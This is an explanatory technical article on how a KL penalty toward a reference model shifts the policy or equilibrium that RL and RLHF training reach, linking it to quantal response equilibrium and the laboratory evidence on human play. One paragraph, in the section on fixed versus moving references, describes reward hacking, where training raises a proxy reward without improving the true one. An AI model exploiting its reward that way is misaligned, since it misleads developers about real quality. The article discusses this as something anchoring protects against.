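# What anchoring a policy to a reference model does to the equilibrium it reaches

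## What does it mean to anchor a policy, and in what sense does training reach an equilibrium?

In reinforcement learning, a system acts and receives a numerical score, called a reward, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring actions more likely. Many methods also penalize the system for moving away from a fixed reference model. For a language model, the reference is usually the model as it was before this stage of training, when it could already write fluent answers. The penalty keeps the new model close to the old one, and people in the field often call it an anchor.

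If the penalty for departing from the reference model stays in place until training ends, training converges to a different policy than it would under the reward alone. When several learners train against each other, the point they converge to is a game-theoretic equilibrium, and the penalty shifts that too. We need a few definitions to measure the shift.

### Policies and the distance between them

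A policy π assigns probabilities to actions, given a situation. For a language model the situation is a prompt x and the action is a complete response y, so π(y|x) is the chance that the model answers x with y. (The formulas below leave out x wherever a single prompt is enough.) The reference, π_ref, is also a policy, one that training leaves untouched. The usual measure of the gap between the two is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

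KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ_y π(y) · log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

The divergence of π from π_ref is the average, over responses sampled from π, of the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability under π and its probability under π_ref. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is zero when the two policies are the same and positive otherwise.

Suppose a prompt has two possible replies, A and B, and the reference gives A 80% of the time. A policy that splits evenly between them is 0.5·ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5·ln(0.5/0.2) ≈ 0.22 nats from the reference. A policy that always gives B is ln 5 ≈ 1.61 nats away, while one that always gives A is ln 1.25 ≈ 0.22 nats away, exactly as far as the even split. The measure therefore increases much more when a policy settles on a reply that the reference seldom gave than when it drops a reply that the reference sometimes gave.

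Some methods instead reward the policy's entropy, or randomness, which is equivalent to anchoring it to a uniform reference. If π_ref spreads its probability evenly over n actions, then KL(π‖π_ref) = log n − H(π), where H(π) is the entropy of π, so an entropy bonus and a penalty for leaving the uniform policy differ only by a constant. A uniform reference makes sense in a game with three moves, but for a language model it would mean random strings of text, which is why the reference there is a trained model.

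### One learner

With a single learner and a reward r(y), the anchored objective is to choose π so as to maximize

E_π[ r(y) ] − β · KL(π‖π_ref)

where E_π is the average over responses drawn from π, and β, the penalty strength, sets the price of one nat in units of reward. A given β therefore means little until one knows the scale of the rewards. The best policy has a closed form:

π_β(y) = π_ref(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) / Z

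Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. In *Lecture 10* of an online course on post-training (adjusting a language model after its initial training on text), Lambert calls this policy the "reward-tilted reference" and derives it by rearranging the objective. Substituting log π_ref = log π_β + log Z − r/β turns the objective into β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π_β). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is never positive and is zero only at π = π_β.

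If reply B in the earlier example earns a reward of 1 and reply A earns 0, the best policy without a penalty always gives B. With the penalty, the best policy gives B 40% of the time at β = 1, about 65% at β = 0.5, and more than 99.9% at β = 0.1. At β ≈ 0.72, it is the even split from before. That split has an average reward of 0.5 and a penalty of 0.16, for a net of 0.34. At the same β, staying at the reference nets 0.20 and always giving B nets −0.16.

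The anchor also makes it hard for the policy to reach responses that the reference rarely gives. Under the formula, the odds between two responses are their odds under the reference multiplied by exp of the reward gap over β. If the reference gives one response a million times less often than another, the rarer response needs a reward advantage of about 13.8β to become equally likely. A response with zero probability under the reference stays at zero whatever its reward.

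An equilibrium is a state in which no player can gain by changing only its own policy. With one player, that condition is just optimality, and the rearranged objective shows that any other policy π scores lower than the optimum π_β by β·KL(π‖π_β). The term "equilibrium" becomes useful when the reward also depends on what another player does.

### Two learners

In rock-paper-scissors, suppose a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. A move's average score depends on the opponent's policy. Paper, for example, scores higher the more often the opponent plays rock and lower the more often they play scissors. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing policy alone. The only Nash equilibrium in this game is for both players to choose each move a third of the time.

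Exploitability measures how far a policy falls short of that standard. It is the amount an opponent could gain by playing the best response to the policy. If a policy plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, an opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, for an average gain of 0.25 per round. That policy's exploitability is therefore 0.25, while the uniform policy's is zero.

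In a two-player game, each player can have a reference policy and a penalty for moving away from it. The Nash equilibrium of this penalized game is called the regularized equilibrium. Each player's policy is then a tilted reference of the kind above, with rewards that depend on the other player's behaviour. With a uniform reference, the regularized equilibrium is the same as the logit quantal response equilibrium, a model of imperfect human play from behavioural economics. Exploitability always refers to the original game, without the penalties, so a regularized equilibrium can be exploitable even though neither player can gain by changing policy alone in the penalized game.

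### Human preferences as a game

Training a chatbot less obviously involves a game. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and developers use these comparisons to fit a reward model that gives every response one score. They usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer y to y′ depends only on the difference between the two scores. They then train the language model to produce higher-scoring responses, which is again a problem with one learner.

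Giving each response a single score cannot represent cyclic preferences, which can arise even when every individual is consistent. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) shows this with three people and three responses. One person ranks the responses y₃, y₁, y₂ from best to worst, another y₂, y₃, y₁, and the last y₁, y₂, y₃. A randomly chosen person prefers y₁ to y₂, y₂ to y₃, and y₃ to y₁, each with probability 2/3. Any scores that matched these majorities would have to put y₁ above itself. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three responses the same score, so it predicts a probability of 1/2 for every pair instead of 2/3.

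Munos and colleagues therefore keep the pairwise preferences and turn them into a game. Two players respond to the same prompt, and each player's payoff is the probability that people prefer that player's response. A policy that always answers y₁ loses two times in three to an opponent who always answers y₃. The even mixture of all three responses wins half the time against any opponent, and it is the Nash equilibrium.

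They also argue that the equilibrium treats a divided public better than a score does. In a related example, the population consists of three types of people, each with one firm preference and otherwise indifferent, and the firm preferences again form a circle. If the types make up 30%, 35% and 35% of the population, the equilibrium gives the three responses probabilities of 35%, 35% and 30%. A policy that maximizes the fitted reward gives one response every time, and a small shift in the population can switch it to a different one. Part of this contrast comes from leaving out the penalty. The reward gaps in this example are small, so with a non-negligible penalty the one-learner formula would keep the policy close to its reference. Even with the penalty, though, a single score cannot represent the circular preferences.

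Munos and colleagues then add the anchor (their τ is β here, and their μ is π_ref). Each player's payoff falls by β times that player's own divergence from the reference and rises by β times the opponent's. They prove that this game has exactly one Nash equilibrium. They give two reasons for the penalty, both of which assume that the reference is worth staying near. A learned preference model is likely to be more accurate on responses like those the reference produces, and it may be essential to stay near a policy known to be safe.

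Training may not reach the equilibrium. Many standard learning rules for games can circle a Nash equilibrium indefinitely, so that only the average of all past policies converges. Munos and colleagues prove that the current policy in their algorithm, Nash-MD, converges to the regularized equilibrium, and that after T steps the remaining divergence is at most 8/(β²(T+1)). This bound falls below 0.1 nats after about 8,000 steps at β = 0.1, and after about 800,000 at β = 0.01. The theorem covers policies stored as a table of probabilities, with exact preferences.

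The evidence is thinner for language models, which are neural networks that learn from samples. In a summarization experiment, Munos and colleagues trained several variants and had a large language model judge them in pairs. The variant whose training opponent was mostly the current policy, mixed with a little of the reference, won 59% of comparisons against a model trained by pure self-play and 84% against one trained only against the reference. These win rates rank the models but don't measure how far any of them is from the equilibrium. For large models, it is therefore safest to read "equilibrium" as the point toward which the objective pushes the policy.

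### Where fixed references are in use

Anchoring is still common when the reward comes from human preferences. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes KL penalties as widely used to stabilize training and preserve the model's existing behaviour. Lambert presents the penalty as a standard part of RLHF. The first RLHF work on language models set a target divergence and used a controller to adjust the penalty coefficient β to reach it. Later work mostly used a small constant β, such as the 0.05 in open-instruct, a public training codebase.

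Programs that learn games by self-play have also used anchoring. Munos and colleagues relate their method to regularized Nash dynamics, which a 2022 Stratego program used, and to magnetic mirror descent, whose "magnet" is a reference policy.

Training for reasoning and agents has moved away from the fixed reference. The reward often comes from a check, such as whether a mathematical answer is right, and Lambert regards such rewards as much less prone to over-optimization than learned reward models. Lambert adds that in long tasks with many tool calls, the most important failure is drift between the policy being updated and the policy that generated the data, and that distance from the starting model matters less. For TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, Lambert and co-authors found that a small KL penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and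 they set β to zero.

The technical reports support this, with two complications. *GLM-5* (2026), the report on a Chinese open-weight model, says the developers removed the KL term from the reasoning stage "to accelerate RL improvement". But the last stage of the same pipeline uses fixed references again. To recover skills that successive stages had eroded, the developers used the final checkpoints of earlier stages as teachers and rewarded the model at each token with the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability to its own. Averaged over the model's own outputs, and ignoring clipping, that reward is a negative KL divergence from the teacher, so the anchor is the final stage's entire objective.

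Lambert states that the recipes for Moonshot AI's Kimi models from K2 to K3 have no KL penalty and no reference policy at all. This agrees with the *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) as far as a fixed reference is concerned, but the objective in that report penalizes the squared log-ratio between the new policy and the one that generated the current batch of responses, so it has a reference that moves during training. Huang and colleagues accordingly class the methods behind earlier Kimi models as implicit resets of the reference. Lambert is the only source for the claim about the newest model, which Moonshot AI introduced in *Kimi K3* (2026) in July.

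A fixed reference changes where training ends, while a moving one only limits the size of each step toward the end point set by the reward. In the example of replies A and B, with the reference fixed at 80% A and β at 0.72, training settles at an even split, and further training doesn't change that. Suppose instead that the developers reset the reference to the latest policy each time training settles. Each round then multiplies the odds of B by four, so B's share rises from 20% to 50%, 80%, 94% and 98%, approaching certainty.

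Whether that change is welcome depends on whether the reward is right, which the formula does not capture. The reward used in training is a proxy reward, meant to measure a true reward such as how useful an answer is. If B deserves its score, the anchor at β = 0.72 leaves the model giving the worse reply half the time because the reference model favored it. If B merely exploits a flaw in the scoring, the same anchor prevents the model from giving B more than half the time. Training that raises the proxy reward without improving the true one is called reward exploitation, or reward hacking, and protection against it is a main argument for anchoring. The opposing worry is that the reference has its own flaws and the penalty discourages the model from correcting them. In a game, the opponent also responds to the anchored policy, so the equilibrium can move in a direction that neither player's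 reference would suggest.

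## What is quantal response equilibrium, and does it describe how people play?

Economists studied this kind of equilibrium in people long before anyone anchored a language model. Laboratory subjects seldom play a Nash equilibrium exactly, and they often deviate from it in consistent directions. *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1995) proposed a way to predict these deviations. In a quantal response equilibrium (QRE), players choose better actions more often than worse ones but never with certainty, and they hold correct beliefs about how often everyone else chooses each action.

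Finding a QRE starts with a guess about the opponent's choice probabilities. The guess gives each of a player's actions an expected payoff, and a response rule turns those payoffs into probabilities, with higher payoffs getting higher probabilities. The same steps apply to the opponent. If the resulting probabilities match the guesses for every player, they form a QRE. McKelvey and Palfrey prove that one always exists.

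The usual response rule is the logit:

π(a) = exp( λ·u(a) ) / Σ_b exp( λ·u(b) )

Here u(a) is the expected payoff of action a and λ is the precision. This is the tilted-reference formula with λ = 1/β and a uniform reference, whose equal probabilities cancel. At λ = 0 (an infinitely strong penalty), players choose at random. As λ grows without limit (β goes to zero), each player puts all the probability on the best action and the equilibria approach Nash equilibria. In almost every game, this limit selects one Nash equilibrium.

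Adding a constant to every payoff doesn't change the choice probabilities, but doubling every payoff has the same effect as doubling the precision λ. A fitted λ therefore depends on the units of the payoffs, and an estimate based on dollars must be converted before it can be compared with one based on cents.

### Where the logit formula comes from

Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, trace the idea of noisy choice to psychology experiments in which people judged which of two lights or sounds was more intense. Their answers tracked the difference in intensity but were erratic when it was small. In a game, expected payoffs take the place of intensities.

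One derivation of the logit adds a random shock to the payoff of each action, and the player picks the action with the highest total. The shock might be a miscalculation or a private reason the researcher cannot observe. If the shocks are independent draws from one double exponential distribution, scaled by β, the difference between any two of them follows a logistic curve, and the choice probabilities follow the logit formula exactly. Normally distributed shocks give a similar rule, called probit. On this account, players always maximize the payoff plus the shock, and their choices look random only to an observer who can't see the shocks.

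The other derivation has no shocks. The player chooses a whole policy to maximize expected payoff minus a penalty for precision, which is β for each nat by which the policy's entropy falls below that of uniformly random play. That shortfall is the KL divergence from a uniform reference, so the player has the same anchored objective as a single learner, and the solution is again the logit.

Both derivations give the same probabilities, so we can't tell from choices in a single game which is right. The second, not the first, carries over to training, because the penalty is a term in the objective. *Exploration vs Exploitation, Impulse Balance Equilibrium, and a Specification Test* offers another rationale: players balance using what has worked so far against trying alternatives. Entropy bonuses in reinforcement learning often have the same purpose.

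In 2015 Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay derived a logit with unequal prior weights. Their decision-maker does not know the payoffs and gives up some utility to learn about them before choosing. The optimal choice probabilities are proportional to π₀(a)·exp(u(a)/β), where π₀(a) is how often the decision-maker chooses a on average across all the situations that might arise. This has the same form as a policy anchored to a non-uniform reference, but the weights are the decision-maker's own average behaviour, so unlike a training reference, they shift when incentives change. When all the options look alike beforehand, the weights are equal and the formula reduces to the ordinary logit.

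### Matching pennies with unequal prizes

In the game that made QRE interesting to experimenters, a Row player chooses up or down and a Column player chooses left or right. Row wins X at up-left and 1 at down-right, and Column wins 1 in the other two cases. If X is 1, each player should flip a coin to choose.

In the Nash equilibrium, Row plays up exactly half the time even when X rises from 4 to 9, because any other mixture would give Column a reason to always pick one side. Only Column's play changes, from choosing right 80% of the time when X is 4 to 90% when X is 9. Common sense suggests that Row would also change, choosing up more often when X is higher.

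Jack Ochs ran this experiment in 1995 with X at 1, 4 and 9. *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2002) reports that sixteen subjects played each game for 56 to 64 rounds, in fixed roles against randomly chosen opponents. The prizes were lottery tickets. Row players chose up more often when X was higher, contrary to the Nash prediction.

QRE accounts for the direction. When X is larger, up is more attractive to Row against any given opponent, so Row chooses it more. Column responds by choosing right more often, which weakens Row's incentive without removing it. In *Doing statistical game theory*, Turocy (2016) reproduced McKelvey and Palfrey's fits for the game with X = 4. The payoffs are in 1982 US cents, and Row's large prize is worth about 1.1 cents. In the Nash equilibrium, Row chooses up 50% of the time and Column chooses left 20% of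 the time.

| Rounds | Up, observed | Up, fitted | Left, observed | Left, fitted | λ (per cent of payoff, 1982 US) | β (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 52.7% | 61.6% | 36.6% | 38.3% | 1.85 | 0.54 |
| 17–32 | 57.3% | 61.0% | 39.3% | 40.5% | 1.57 | 0.64 |
| 33–48 | 61.0% | 61.4% | 30.2% | 30.1% | 3.31 | 0.30 |
| 49–52 | 45.5% | 50.0% | 28.5% | 20.0% | effectively infinite | 0 |

The fit is very close in rounds 33 to 48. In earlier rounds, Column's play roughly matched the fitted equilibrium, but Row responded less to the large prize than the equilibrium implies. In the last four rounds, Row chose up less than half the time. No logit equilibrium of this game allows that, so the fitting procedure ended at the boundary, which is the Nash equilibrium. This estimate doesn't show that people had learned to play Nash.

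Estimates of λ are also imprecise. When Turocy simulated 100 samples of 50 plays each with a true λ of 1.5, the estimates ranged from 0 to 5.2.

Goeree and Holt (2001), in *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions*, had subjects play a similar game only once. When Row's top-left payoff was 80 cents, which made the game symmetric, 48% of Row players chose the top action. At 320 cents 96% did, and at 44 cents 8% did. Nash equilibrium predicts 50% in all three cases. The swings are much larger than in Ochs's data, but they are clearer evidence against Nash than for QRE. Subjects who play only once have no chance to learn how opponents behave, so there is little reason to expect them to hold the correct beliefs that QRE requires.

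Goeree and colleagues found that the logit equilibrium, with a single β of 0.66 for all of Ochs's games, also overshoots by predicting that Row responds more strongly to the large prize than Row players did. They suspected risk aversion, which makes a big prize worth less to a player than its face value, and designed a game to separate it from noise. Each player had a safe action, paying 160 or 200 cents, and a risky one, paying 10 or 370. They proved that if players care only about their average winnings, Column chooses the risky action at least half the time in every QRE whose shocks are independent and identically distributed. In six sessions with 10 to 12 subjects each, Column players chose the risky action 35% of the time overall, and less than half the time in every session.

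Adding a risk-aversion parameter fixed the model's poor fit. The parameter's estimated value was between 0.42 and 0.44 in three separate sets of matching pennies games (zero would mean indifference to risk), and 0.31 when estimated from the subjects' choices between simple lotteries. The lottery estimate makes the fix more convincing because it did not come from the games. The error parameter β was far less stable, with estimates of 0.010, 0.042 and 0.150 in the three sets of games. Goeree and colleagues attributed this variation to differences in payoff scale, subjects and procedure.

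### The traveller's dilemma

Two travellers each claim compensation for a lost item, within fixed limits. Both receive the lower of the two claims, but the lower claimant also gets a bonus and the higher claimant pays a penalty of the same size. A player who claims one cent less than the other gives up a cent but earns the bonus, so each player wants to undercut. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to make the lowest allowed claim, whether the penalty is 5 cents or 180.

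The size of the penalty strongly affects what people claim. In Goeree and Holt's one-shot version, claims could range from 180 to 300 cents. About four in five subjects made the lowest claim when the penalty was 180 cents, and about the same share made the highest claim when it was 5 cents.

The size of the penalty matters when the other player's choices are noisy. Suppose the other player's claim is equally likely to fall anywhere between 180 and 300 cents. Raising your own claim by one cent earns an extra cent if the other claim is higher, but it also has a 1-in-120 chance of overtaking the other claim, which turns the bonus into a penalty. With a penalty of 5 cents, overtaking loses 10 cents, or 0.08 cents on average, so raising the claim is profitable up to about 290. With a penalty of 180 cents, the average loss is 3 cents, which is more than the one cent to be gained, so the best claim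 is 180. When both players reason this way about noisy opponents, high claims encourage high claims, and the equilibrium can be far from the Nash equilibrium even though each player's errors are modest.

Monica Capra and co-authors had already run a repeated version in 1999, with claims from 80 to 200 cents and penalties from 5 to 80 cents. Claims ended near the top of the range at the lowest penalties and near the bottom at the highest. A single β of roughly 8 cents, equivalent to a λ of about 0.12 per penny, reproduced this pattern across penalties.

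That estimate also held up fairly well in a harder test, a later experiment in which two sellers chose prices between 60 and 160. The cheaper seller sold one unit, and the other had to match that price and sold a fraction α of a unit. The Nash price is 60 for any α below 1, but average prices were about 69 when α was 0.2 and 121 when it was 0.8. Goeree and colleagues report that the precision from the traveller's dilemma gives predicted averages of 78 and 128. These are a little high, but nobody had adjusted the precision to fit the prices.

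QRE may not be the only explanation of how people play the traveller's dilemma. Becchetti, Basu and Stanca varied the two players' penalties separately in *Experiments with the Traveler's Dilemma*. Changing a subject's own penalty accounted for the whole effect of changing both. The opponent's penalty did lower claims when the subject's own was small, as we would expect if the subject anticipated the opponent's response. A chapter of *Three Essays in Behavioural and Experimental Economics* (2022) instead treats players as reasoning a limited number of steps from an initial belief about how an unstrategic person would play. Its subjects, who received no feedback between rounds, differed in how far they reasoned. Such differences can produce departures from Nash even if no one holds the correct beliefs that QRE assumes.

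### Can any data refute QRE?

Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, raised a more basic objection. They proved that if the researcher may choose any distribution for the payoff shocks, QRE can match any pattern of choices in any finite game, provided every action has some probability. This remains true if the shocks must be independent across actions, or if they must all have the same distribution, but imposing both requirements together rules out some patterns.

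A single decision shows how this works. Suppose action A has a payoff of 1 and action B has a payoff of 2. B has no shock, while A has a shock of +2 with probability 0.9 and −18 otherwise. A's shock averages zero, yet A looks better than B 90% of the time, so the player usually chooses the worse action. A researcher could "explain" any frequency of choosing A by changing 0.9 to another number.

Goeree and colleagues reply that nearly all applied work assumes independent and identically distributed shocks, under which the action with the higher expected payoff must be chosen more often. Regular QRE, which they proposed in 2005, requires by definition that every action have positive probability, that probabilities change smoothly with payoffs, that raising an action's expected payoff raise its probability, and that better actions be more likely than worse ones. *Quantal Response Equilibrium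 with Symmetry* adds conditions on how the choice rule treats different players and actions. These conditions narrow the predictions further and keep the logit as a special case.

How much this rules out depends on the game. In a prisoner's dilemma, QRE with such shocks predicts only that the cooperation rate is below one half. It predicts more in the volunteer's dilemma, where everyone in a group benefits if at least one person pays a cost. In the Nash equilibrium, the chance that nobody volunteers rises with group size, but under QRE with any fixed, finite logit precision, it must eventually fall towards zero. In an experiment with groups of up to 12, it fell steadily from three players upward. Results from the safe-and-risky game refuted the version of QRE with risk-neutral players.

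Haile and colleagues do not reject QRE, but they recommend testing it by comparing behaviour across games with the shock distribution held fixed, since a good fit in one game with a freshly estimated λ may mean little. The results are mixed. QRE did reasonably well on this test in the price experiment. But Haile and colleagues cite a study by Goeree, Holt and Palfrey that formally rejected a fixed distribution, and another by Camerer, Ho and Chong in which a fixed distribution predicted poorly across games. Other researchers found that the best-fitting precision changed as players gained experience.

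The plain logit model with one λ for everybody is particularly weak at predicting the effects of payoff size. In *The Effects of Payoff Magnitude and Heterogeneity on Behavior in 2x2 Games* (2000), McKelvey, Palfrey and Roberto Weber multiplied some payoffs in matching pennies by four, which should have sharpened the affected player's choices. They found little support for the predicted effects and a significantly better fit when λ varied between players. Goeree and colleagues later showed that risk aversion could explain the same data, because larger stakes both sharpen choices and strengthen risk aversion, and the two effects nearly cancel.

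### Rival equilibrium concepts

Predicting play better than Nash is only weak support for QRE if other theories do so too. In 2008 Reinhard Selten and Thorsten Chmura compared five concepts on twelve games with two players and two actions each, and ranked QRE above Nash but below the other three. Two of those three assume that players respond to small samples of past experience. The third, impulse balance equilibrium, assumes that players adjust towards whatever would have paid more in the last round, with losses counting double.

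Christoph Brunner, Colin Camerer and Jacob Goeree reanalysed the data and corrected errors in the calculations. Nash still fitted worst, but the other four now fitted about equally well. They also pointed out that impulse balance had loss aversion built in. When they added loss aversion to the competing models and looked at further experiments, those models did better. So the evidence for soft responses is good, but the evidence for the logit formula in particular is weaker, because quite different accounts of how people choose fit about as well.

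Goeree later moved away from the formula. In 2018, he and Philippos Louis introduced M equilibrium, which has no precision parameter and does not require correct beliefs. Players must choose an action more often the better they believe it to be. They can be wrong about the exact frequencies of other players' actions, but their beliefs must rank their own actions in the same order as the true expected payoffs. M equilibrium predicts regions of possible behaviour, which contain the logit equilibria. This makes it a safer description of how people play, but a less precise guide to how far play will lie from a Nash equilibrium.

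### Human error and a designer's choice

In these experiments, researchers infer β from behaviour. It stands for inattention, miscalculation, or motives that the payoffs leave out. In training, developers choose β and can set it to zero. They also choose the reference, which is normally uniform in QRE models of human play.

A good fit to human data is therefore no reason to want the same displacement in a trained policy. In the price experiment, QRE correctly predicts that sellers will charge about twice the Nash price when competition is weak. The higher price is good for sellers and bad for their customers, and the accuracy of the prediction doesn't settle whose interests should count. In the volunteer's dilemma, the same kind of noise makes it more likely that somebody in a large group will help. A developer who sets β needs to know where the penalty will move the policy and whether that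 is an improvement, and the laboratory evidence doesn't help with the second question.

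## How far, and in which direction, does the penalty move the equilibrium?

In the preference game, one equation determines where the penalty moves the equilibrium. For a single prompt, let P be the matrix whose entry for responses y and y′ is the probability that people prefer y to y′. The win rate of y against an opponent with policy σ is the probability that y wins, (Pσ)(y). This is the average of y's row of P, weighted by how often σ gives each response.

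### The equation for the equilibrium

Against an opponent with a fixed policy σ, a player faces the one-learner problem again, with the win rate as the reward. (The opponent's penalty also enters the player's payoff, but the player can't influence it.) The best reply is therefore the reference tilted by the win rates. Its value (the average win rate minus the player's own penalty) is β·log Z, where Z is again the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) derives the same result for a game in which one player sees the other's response before answering.

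At an equilibrium, each player's policy is the best reply to the other's. Both players turn out to use the same policy π*, so the condition becomes

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp( (Pπ*)(y)/β ) / Z

*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues, 2026) describes the equilibrium in terms of logits, which are log-probabilities up to a constant. The equilibrium's logits are the reference's logits plus the win rates divided by β. At β = 0.1, ten extra percentage points of win rate multiply a response's odds by e, or about 2.7, and at β = 0.01, one extra point has the same effect.

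Because π* appears on both sides of the equation, the solution, as with any QRE, is a policy that reproduces itself when substituted into the right-hand side. The equilibrium therefore need not lie on the path between the reference and the Nash equilibrium.

### Why there is only one equilibrium

The equilibrium is unique because, in the one-learner problem, any policy scores lower than the best one by β times its KL divergence from the best one. Suppose π and σ are both equilibrium policies, so each is the best reply to itself. Then against π, σ scores β·KL(σ‖π) less than π does, and against σ, π scores β·KL(π‖σ) less than σ does.

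When we add the two shortfalls, the penalties for leaving the reference cancel, because each policy's penalty enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. This leaves the win rates of π against itself and σ against itself, minus those of σ against π and π against σ. A policy wins half the time against itself, so the first two add up to 1. When π meets σ, one of them wins, so the other two also add up to 1. The total shortfall is therefore zero. Since neither divergence can be negative, both must be zero, so π and σ are the same policy. The same sum also rules out an equilibrium in which the two players use different policies.

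Munos and colleagues use the same cancellation and a general theorem on games with concave payoffs to prove that the equilibrium is unique. The proof works only if β is positive and the payoffs have a constant sum. If both players earned 1 for giving the same response and 0 otherwise, their payoffs would not cancel. With a small β, that game has several equilibria, and the reference can influence which one training reaches.

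Horwitz and colleagues call the solution "a unique quantal response equilibrium" (QRE). *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (2026) likewise traces the idea of regularizing a preference game to McKelvey and Palfrey. The term is exact only with a uniform reference. An earlier paper by Horwitz and the same colleagues, *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Gonzales and colleagues, 2026), defines a QRE as an equilibrium in which an action with a higher expected payoff always has a higher probability. An anchored policy can violate this, because if the reference seldom gives the better of two responses, the equilibrium may seldom give it either.

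The equation for π* is the ordinary logit formula for a game with changed payoffs, in which giving response y also adds β·log π_ref(y) to the player's payoff. We can therefore call π* a logit equilibrium of that game. The added term is never positive, and it is very negative for responses that the reference rarely gives. The players are noisy in the usual way, but the changed payoffs favour responses that the reference gives often.

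### How much an opponent can gain

In the preference game, exploitability is the amount by which an opponent's best response wins more than half the time. The penalty puts a ceiling on it. Suppose both players use π*, and one of them considers always giving response y instead. That player's win rate becomes (Pπ*)(y). The divergence of a policy that always gives y is log(1/π_ref(y)), so the penalty becomes β times that. Since π* is an equilibrium of the penalized game, the switch can't pay:

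(Pπ*)(y) − β·log(1/π_ref(y)) ≤ 1/2 − β·KL(π*‖π_ref)

Moving the penalties to the right and dropping the last term, which only helps, gives

(Pπ*)(y) − 1/2 ≤ β·log(1/π_ref(y))

An opponent who switches to y therefore gains at most β·log(1/π_ref(y)). If the reference model produces y a quarter of the time and β is 0.1, the gain is at most 0.139, so the opponent wins at most 63.9% of comparisons. Each tenfold drop in π_ref(y) raises the bound by only about 2.3β.

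Theorists use bounds of this kind to decide how small β must be. With a uniform reference over a set of responses Y, the penalty changes payoffs by at most β·log|Y|, so *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) sets β = ε/(4·log|Y|) to come within ε of the unpenalized equilibrium. *The Power of Regularization in Solving Extensive-Form Games* (2022) chooses β the same way for games with many successive moves, dividing ε by four times the largest possible value of the penalty term. piKL, an algorithm that anchors its play to a model of human players, has a related guarantee.

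The recipe works well for small games but is unworkable for text. With three responses and ε = 0.01, β should be about 0.0023. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) can write 50,000²⁰⁰ different texts of 200 tokens. The logarithm of that number is about 2,164, so for the same ε, β would have to be close to one millionth.

A trained reference lowers the ceiling, but not enough for the bound to rule anything out. Suppose it gives the tokens of a 200-token reply an average log-probability of −1, or a probability of about 37% per token. The whole reply then has a probability of e⁻²⁰⁰, and the ceiling is 200β. In their summarization experiments, Munos and colleagues tried values of β from 0.005 to 0.02, which give ceilings from 1 to 4. They chose 0.008, which gives 1.6. All of these ceilings are above 0.5, and the gain can never exceed 0.5 because no opponent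 can win more than 100% of comparisons.

This argument gives no guarantee against one particular text, but that doesn't make the equilibrium easy to exploit. The argument works better for kinds of text. An opponent could sample from the reference but keep only replies of some kind S, such as those that contain a joke. This policy's divergence from the reference is log(1/π_ref(S)), where π_ref(S) is the share of the reference's replies that are of kind S. The same steps then limit the opponent's gain to β·log(1/π_ref(S)). If 1% of the reference's replies contain a joke and β is 0.008, an opponent who keeps only those replies gains at most 0.037.

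When β is small, an opponent can gain little against π* by using a kind of reply that the reference produces at a measurable rate. This guarantee covers only the average reply of that kind, so a single brilliant joke that the reference would almost never write could still beat π* nearly every time.

### How far a probability can move

The equation for π* also limits how far any response's probability can move from its reference value. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so exp((Pπ*)(y)/β) lies between 1 and exp(1/β). The constant Z is the average of these numbers under the reference, so it lies in the same range. The ratio π*(y)/π_ref(y) is one such number divided by another, and therefore

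exp(−1/β) ≤ π*(y)/π_ref(y) ≤ exp(1/β)

Unlike the limit on exploitability, this limit doesn't depend on how rare the response is. We can tighten its lower end because π* wins half the time against itself. The value formula then gives β·log Z = 1/2 − β·KL(π*‖π_ref), which is at most 1/2. So Z is at most exp(1/(2β)), and no response falls below exp(−1/(2β)) times its reference probability. At β = 0.1, a response can become up to about 22,000 times more likely than under the reference, but at most about 148 times less likely.

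The lower limit means that if the reference gives a harmful reply once in a thousand answers, the equilibrium at β = 0.1 still gives it at least once in about 150,000, even if people always prefer the alternatives. At β = 0.008, both limits are so loose that they hardly constrain anything, with the upper one at about 10⁵⁴.

A limit on the policy's total movement is more informative at such values. Neither player can gain by returning to the reference, where the penalty is zero. The penalty that π* pays must therefore be no larger than what it wins by leaving:

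KL(π*‖π_ref) ≤ (win rate of π* against the reference − 1/2) / β

In the experiment by Munos and colleagues, the best Nash-MD variant won about 98% of comparisons with its reference, as judged by a large language model. At β = 0.008, an equilibrium policy with that win rate could be up to 60 nats from the reference, while one with a 60% win rate could be at most 12.5 nats away. The anchor therefore allows larger departures for policies that beat the reference more often.

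These limits describe the equilibrium, but training may stop well short of it. In *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, Nan, Li and colleagues (2026) studied methods that learn only from comparisons between responses they have sampled. Such a method can't learn that people like a response it never produces. For INPO, a standard method of this type, they constructed a game in which the policy stays at least a constant distance from equilibrium unless the number of samples grows roughly like exp(1/(4β)).

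At β = 0.1 that number is only 12, so their result doesn't matter in practice. At β = 0.01 it is about 7 × 10¹⁰, and the method fails on their example with a probability of at least 95% even after some 900 million samples. They designed the example as a worst case, but the mechanism is general. With a small β, the equilibrium can lie far from the reference, but training may not have the data needed to find it, so a trained policy may be closer to its reference than the equilibrium is. Nan and colleagues propose a method that deliberately searches for informative responses, and they prove that it doesn't need exponentially many samples.

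### A good reply that the reference seldom gives

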